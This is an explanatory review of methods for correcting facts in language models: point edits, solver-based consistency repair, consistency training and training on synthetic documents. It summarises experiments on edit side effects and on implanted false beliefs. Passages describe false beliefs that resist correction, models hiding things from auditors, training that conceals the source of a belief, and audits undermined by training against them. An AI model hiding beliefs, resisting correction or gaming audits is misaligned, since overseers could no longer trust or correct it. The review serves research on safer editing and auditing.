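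Finally, the auditor needs a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the disputed answer. The French translation is a good one, because it revealed what the model assumed about the user without asking. A detector that reads the model's activations can provide another, but only if it is accurate enough. In the earlier example, about 3% of the models that contradicted themselves were lying. If a detector is right 65% of the time about both liars and honest models, and its errors are unrelated to the contradictions, then a model it flags from this group has only about a 5% chance of lying. That chance would be 11% if the detector were right 82% of the time, and 73% if it were right 99% of the time.

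## Is repairing consistency safer than editing single facts?

Repairing consistency outside the model's weights is safer in most respects than editing single facts, because people can inspect and undo the repair. Repairing it by changing the weights is not clearly safer. Editing a single fact often leaves related answers unchanged, so a mistaken edit creates contradictions that an audit can find. A repair that makes the related answers agree with the mistake spreads it further and removes those contradictions.

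### What a point edit does

A point edit starts with a fact written as a subject, a relation and an object. After Lionel Messi changed clubs in 2023, for example, the new fact was ("Lionel Messi", "plays for", "Inter Miami"). An editing method changes the model's weights until the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" produces "Inter Miami" instead of "Paris Saint-Germain".

Some answers to related questions should then change, and others should not.

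| Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Which club does Messi play for? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami |
| Which league does he play in? | Ligue 1 | Major League Soccer |
| Where does he live? | Probably near Paris | Probably near Miami |
| In which country was he born? | Argentina | Argentina |
| Where is Paris Saint-Germain based? | Paris | Paris |

The edit request contains only the first row. Everything else depends on how the change to the weights happens to affect other prompts.

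### Why the right result is hard to define

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing inherits the old philosophical problem of how someone should revise their beliefs when they learn something new. They list 12 open problems, several of which would remain even if an editing method could produce any result its users wanted.

The right response to new information depends on background beliefs. "All ravens are black" means the same as "everything that isn't black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple is some evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are still unchecked. If every raven so far was black and only one object is left, finding that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. With billions of objects left, the apple is almost no evidence. Two models with different background beliefs could therefore respond differently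 to the same edit and both be rational. To judge an edited model, a tester would first have to find out what else it believed.

Another problem is that a new fact can be true in many possible worlds. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and nobody can say exactly what probability the model should give to each. The same problem arises with ordinary facts. If the British prime minister moved out of 10 Downing Street, there would be many plausible new addresses.

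An editing method also usually receives only the prompt and the new answer, without the source of the claim or the evidence for it. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know both. Developers may want a model to accept their corrections and resist false ones from an untrustworthy user, but the edit request looks the same in both cases. If a model simulates many speakers, it is also unclear whose belief the edit changes.

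Even the strength of a belief is hard to edit, because a model can express it in more than one way. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, a model with 80% confidence might give "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 0.8, or it might always write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure". Raising the token probability to 0.95 wouldn't necessarily change the confidence the model states.

Consistency repair has most of these problems too. Given the rule that Obama and Trudeau have the same nationality, a constraint solver would pick one of the possible worlds, but not necessarily the right one.

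### How poorly edits spread

To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database. Some properties in this world made others more likely. Where someone studied, for example, affected their probable occupation. A Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences gave the exact probabilities before and after each edit:

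P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation given the school) × P(school)

Suppose 70% of one school's graduates are film producers, compared with 10% of another's. If the credence that a woman attended the first school is 0.9 and the credence that she attended the second is 0.1, the credence that she is a producer is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. An edit that changes the school credences to 0.05 and 0.95 should lower the producer credence to 0.13.

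In one test, researchers edited the model's belief about where Grace Stone Coates studied. This should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new place of study but not the new occupation. It didn't even accept a sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

The table covers all the edits that should have changed the answer to a related question.

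| Fact | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The related fact that should change | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |

The average error in the related fact's probability, measured against the Bayesian answer, rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The edits did little harm to facts about other subjects, but they almost never had the consequences they should have.

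Some of this failure comes from the model rather than the edits, since the model broke the rules for "not", "and" and "or" about as badly before editing as afterwards. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They used one editing method, a brief and tightly restricted form of further training, which earlier studies had found competitive with more specialised methods.

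They also point out that almost all tests of editing replace a true answer with a false one. Earlier research found that this is easier than replacing a false answer with a true one, so high success rates in these tests may overstate how well editing corrects a model's mistakes.

### Ripple effects in a larger model

In more recent tests on a larger model, edits spread further but also did more damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editing methods to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed got the right new answer, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

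These results are compatible with those from the artificial world. The unaffected facts there were about other subjects, whereas Huang and colleagues chose facts closely related to the edit, such as the same person's nationality. A test that checks only distant facts can greatly understate an edit's side effects.

A simplified calculation shows why spreading and damage tend to occur together. Many editing methods treat a layer of the network as a lookup table. The activations entering the layer are a key, k, and the weights W turn the key into a value, Wk, which influences the answer. To move that value by r, the simplest change to the weights is

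Δ = r kᵀ / |k|²

This gives Δk = r, as intended. But the value for any other key k′ of the same length also moves, by r times the cosine similarity of the two keys. If the keys for Messi's club and his birthplace have a similarity of 0.8, the value for his birthplace moves 80% as far as the value for his club, and in the same direction. The value for his league might also move toward "Inter Miami", which is not a league.

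The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Related facts updated best at moderate similarity and sometimes did worse when the keys were very close. Huang and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations because they didn't vary the similarity experimentally.

AlphaEdit, one of the five methods, restricts its changes so they don't affect a chosen set of keys. It still had the highest damage rate, 71%, probably because the chosen set didn't protect the neighbours in this test. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan its edits, did best on both measures, with 68% of related facts updated and 54% of other facts damaged.

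Huang and colleagues propose a method that plans how an edit should affect related facts before changing any weights. It looks for new values that suit all of those facts, limits changes near facts that should stay the same, and rejects the edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it rejected about 4% of requests. It scored 58% to 73% on three measures of whether related facts updated, compared with 49% to 69% for the best earlier method on each. On two measures of whether other facts were preserved, it scored 72% and 64%, compared with 59% and 50%. Its success on the edit itself was slightly lower, at 96% compared with 99%.

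This narrows the difference between editing and consistency repair. The method needs rules for which facts should change in order to plan a neighbourhood, much as a solver needs constraints, and those rules can be wrong. When the researchers checked 200 requests from each of three datasets, about 10% of the neighbourhoods contained an invalid or conflicting fact.

### Correcting answers outside the weights

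Mitchell and colleagues showed how to give a system new information without changing the language model. For each question, they added a sentence from a reference document and fixed it as true so their solver couldn't reject it. An entailment model compared the sentence with the language model's four most likely answers, and the solver chose among them. When asked for the first capital of Australia, the language model preferred Canberra. After they added a sentence stating that Melbourne was the initial capital following Federation in 1901, the solver chose Melbourne.

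The gains were small. The researchers scored 2,713 answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer. For the largest of three models, the average score rose from 0.332 to 0.351. Always choosing the best of the four answers would have given 0.423, so the method achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. The method also made some answers worse. One sentence stated that an embryo most likely implants around nine days after ovulation, with a range of 6 to 12 days. The correct answer was about nine days, and the edit lowered the score.

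An edit of this kind is easy to undo because removing the sentence restores the original answer. It also has no effect on questions asked without the sentence. BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and repairs them with a solver, can apply one correction to many questions.

Kassner and colleagues tested this by having a person correct every wrong answer in BeliefBank after the first tenth of the questions, then letting the system continue as usual. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher than the corrected answers alone could explain, so the corrections had also improved other answers. The researchers call this preliminary. They report the number of corrections only as an average of six, but the total was probably much larger, since the first batch contained about 1,250 questions and F1 after it was only about 72.

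A false correction could spread the same way, because the solver would change other answers to fit it. The solver also makes mistakes when no one has entered a false correction, as when it marked "a rat is a cat" as true. But BeliefBank keeps the model's original answers, the constraints and their weights, so someone who notices a strange result can work out which entries caused it, remove them and run the solver again.

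The main weakness of repair outside the weights is that the model still has the old answer. Anyone who uses the model without the solver will get that answer. The model may also rely on it when it writes code or plans a task, because BeliefBank checks only answers to true/false questions. The system also has to run a solver, and sometimes an entailment model, for every question.

### Training a model to be consistent

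Training on constraints avoids that extra machinery by putting the rules into the weights. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, use the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let p be the model's credence that a daffodil is a flower, and q its credence that a daffodil is mortal. The rule forbids only one combination, a daffodil that is a flower but not mortal. Treating the two answers as independent, the model gives that combination a probability of p(1 − q). Training then lowers the loss

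loss = −ln(1 − p(1 − q))

The loss is 0 when the model gives the forbidden combination zero probability, and it rises with that probability. But training can lower the loss either by raising the probability that daffodils are mortal or by lowering the probability that they are flowers. Calanzone and colleagues recognise that the loss can therefore make a model less accurate, so they add known facts to the rule. If the rule also requires that a daffodil is a flower, the only permitted combination is that both claims are true, and the loss becomes −ln(pq).

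The table shows what happens if p starts at 0.9 and q at 0.3.

| Credences | p | q | Loss from the rule alone | Loss with the known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| After accepting "mortal" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| After rejecting "flower" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 3.51 |

With the rule alone, the false repair has a slightly lower loss than the true one. Adding the known fact makes the false repair much worse, so this method's safety depends on having enough correct facts as well as correct rules.

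The researchers trained Macaw-Large with BeliefBank's rules and facts about seven animals and plants, then tested it on 85 others. The training facts left out properties that appear only as consequences of the rules, so the model had to infer them.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large without changes | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD, outside the weights | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the same facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
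| Training on facts and rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to call almost everything false. This is an extreme side effect of training on a narrow set of answers. Ordinary training on a random 10% of all the facts, including consequences, raised F1 to 0.91, slightly above the 0.89 for training with rules, but consistency was slightly lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.93. The rules therefore help most when few facts are available.

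The comparison with ConCoRD favours the trained model because that model had learned the rules behind the answer key and the consistency score, while ConCoRD had to estimate its constraints. The test also covered only animals and plants, so it couldn't detect damage to answers on other subjects. A longer version of the work, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025), combines several kinds of constraint and reports that the benefits extend to similar facts in datasets the model hadn't seen.

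A rule trained into a model's weights affects every subject the model generalises it to. If the rule has exceptions, as "birds fly" does for penguins, training could produce false answers about many subjects, and there would be no list of which answers had changed.

Xu and colleagues trained for a different kind of consistency, in which the model keeps the same answer when the surrounding text changes. They chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B got wrong and taught them to the model with reworded questions and answers. They then froze one copy of the model as a teacher. They gave a second copy each question with extra text in front of it, and trained it to produce the same probabilities the teacher gave without that text.

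| Training method | Accuracy on plain questions | Average accuracy in misleading contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded answers | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Answers with supporting facts | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Consistency across contexts | 93.0% | 60.6% |

The newly learned answers became much harder to dislodge. Accuracy on two general tests was slightly lower than for the model trained only on reworded answers, falling from 82.9% to 80.1% on academic knowledge and from 91.5% to 91.0% on school maths.

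But the second copy learns to match the teacher whether or not the teacher is right. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to protect false information from correction. Resistance to misleading text is useful only if the model can still respond to good evidence, and a test that uses only misleading text can't measure whether it does.

### Coherent false beliefs

Experiments that deliberately implant false beliefs in a model provide the strongest evidence that a coherent change can still be harmful. Researchers implant these beliefs partly to test how the model would behave in situations they can't create, such as one in which it is sure nobody is testing it.

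In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the standard temperature is 350°F. They began with a detailed description of a world where this was true, including reasons for it and its consequences. Such a description specifies many details that a bare edit request leaves open. A language model then wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and the researchers trained the Llama model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They repeated the process with other false facts, usually one per model, and compared it with AlphaEdit and with stating the fact in the prompt.

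The model applied the belief well beyond direct questions about cakes, for example using 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven. The researchers also tested indirect effects, such as by asking the model about safety rules in commercial bakeries or asking it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Across 24 false facts, document training and prompting usually affected answers to these indirect questions. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact without changing the rest, even though the researchers had split each description into many single-sentence edits.

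Unlike prompting, document training also produced beliefs that resisted challenge. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions caused by the false belief. The trained models mostly kept the belief and often tried to persuade the second model of it. Showing a model that its beliefs conflict, as an auditor might, was therefore usually not enough to correct the false one.

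Plausibility made a large difference. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An audit that compared these two answers would find a contradiction. False beliefs that were more plausible were harder to detect. Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true claims in an 8-billion-parameter model. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A consistency audit is likely to have the same weakness, because a plausible falsehood conflicts with less of what the model already believes.

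Document training can also have side effects that ordinary tests miss. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented Ondari River, were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, but their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

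Sutradhar and Roger propose training one model to accept any fact that appears in a marked part of its prompt. Removing the fact from the prompt would remove the belief without retraining. After training on documents about 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts in 86% of simple questions, up from 9%. It kept most of its ability to recognise invented things, but it gave up the beliefs more easily under pressure than models trained on one fact each.

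Although this approach makes a belief easier to remove, it can make the belief harder to trace. When the original model used a false fact from its prompt, it nearly always mentioned the prompt. The researchers counted such mentions as failures, and in a further stage of training they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. They acknowledge that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The same applies to consistency training. If developers train a model on an auditor's rules, a good audit score may show only that the model learned those rules.

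### Comparing the options

| Criterion | Point edit | Repair outside the weights | Consistency training | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Often damages nearby facts | None on the model, but some right answers become wrong | Possible anywhere in the model | Can blur real and invented things |
| Reversibility | Fairly easy, until later edits build on it | Easy | Requires the old weights | Requires the old weights |
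| Traceability | Records the request but not its effects | Records every changed answer | Records only the training data | Records only the documents |
| Spread of a false correction | Uneven | As far as the constraints reach | As far as the model generalises | Wide, including into practical tasks |
| Dependence on constraints | Low, unless it plans related changes | High | High for logical rules, low for training across contexts | Low, but needs a detailed description |
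| Change in the model's own dispositions | Usually narrow | None | Broad | Broad and sometimes hard to reverse by argument |

The best argument for repair is that editing a single fact, even correctly, doesn't update what follows from it, which repair is meant to do. A medical model that reports a dangerous drug interaction when asked but still recommends the combination in treatment plans may be more misleading than one that never learned about the interaction, because its correct answer would suggest that the problem was solved.

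The best argument for point edits is that corrections are sometimes wrong. Suppose a correction has ten consequences. If the correction is right, the model's old answers about all ten are wrong, and if it is wrong, they are all right. A perfectly narrow edit changes only the corrected answer, while a complete repair also changes the other ten. If 90% of corrections are right, repair leaves an average of eight more right answers than the edit does (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). But when the correction is wrong, repair produces eleven false answers that agree with one another, while the edit produces one false answer that is easier to find because it conflicts with ten true ones.

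In practice, editing a single fact can also damage others, as happened with GPT-J. Such edits can therefore have the disadvantages of both approaches, because they can fail to update some related facts while breaking others. This weakens the case for editing the weights as a cautious option, at least with current methods.

Most corrections seem safer to make first in a solver or a stored list of facts outside the model. Developers can test a correction there, see which other answers it changes, and withdraw it if those changes look wrong. They should still audit the model without the solver. If a model contradicts itself because it is hiding something, repairing its answers would remove the warning sign without fixing the cause.

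Changing the weights makes more sense when the model has to act on the correction by itself, for example as an agent that writes and runs code. Developers could then keep some rules and facts out of training and use them for auditing. They could also check related facts that should stay the same, which are easy to overlook if the tests cover only the intended consequences.

None of these studies directly compares the safety of consistency repair and point edits. Calanzone and colleagues compare repair inside and outside the weights, and Slocum and colleagues compare point edits with prompting and document training. Huang and colleagues compare editing methods with one another. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers would give each kind of system the same corrections, some of them deliberately false. They would then measure how many related and unrelated answers changed, whether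 they could undo the changes, and whether auditors who didn't know which corrections were false could find the false ones.
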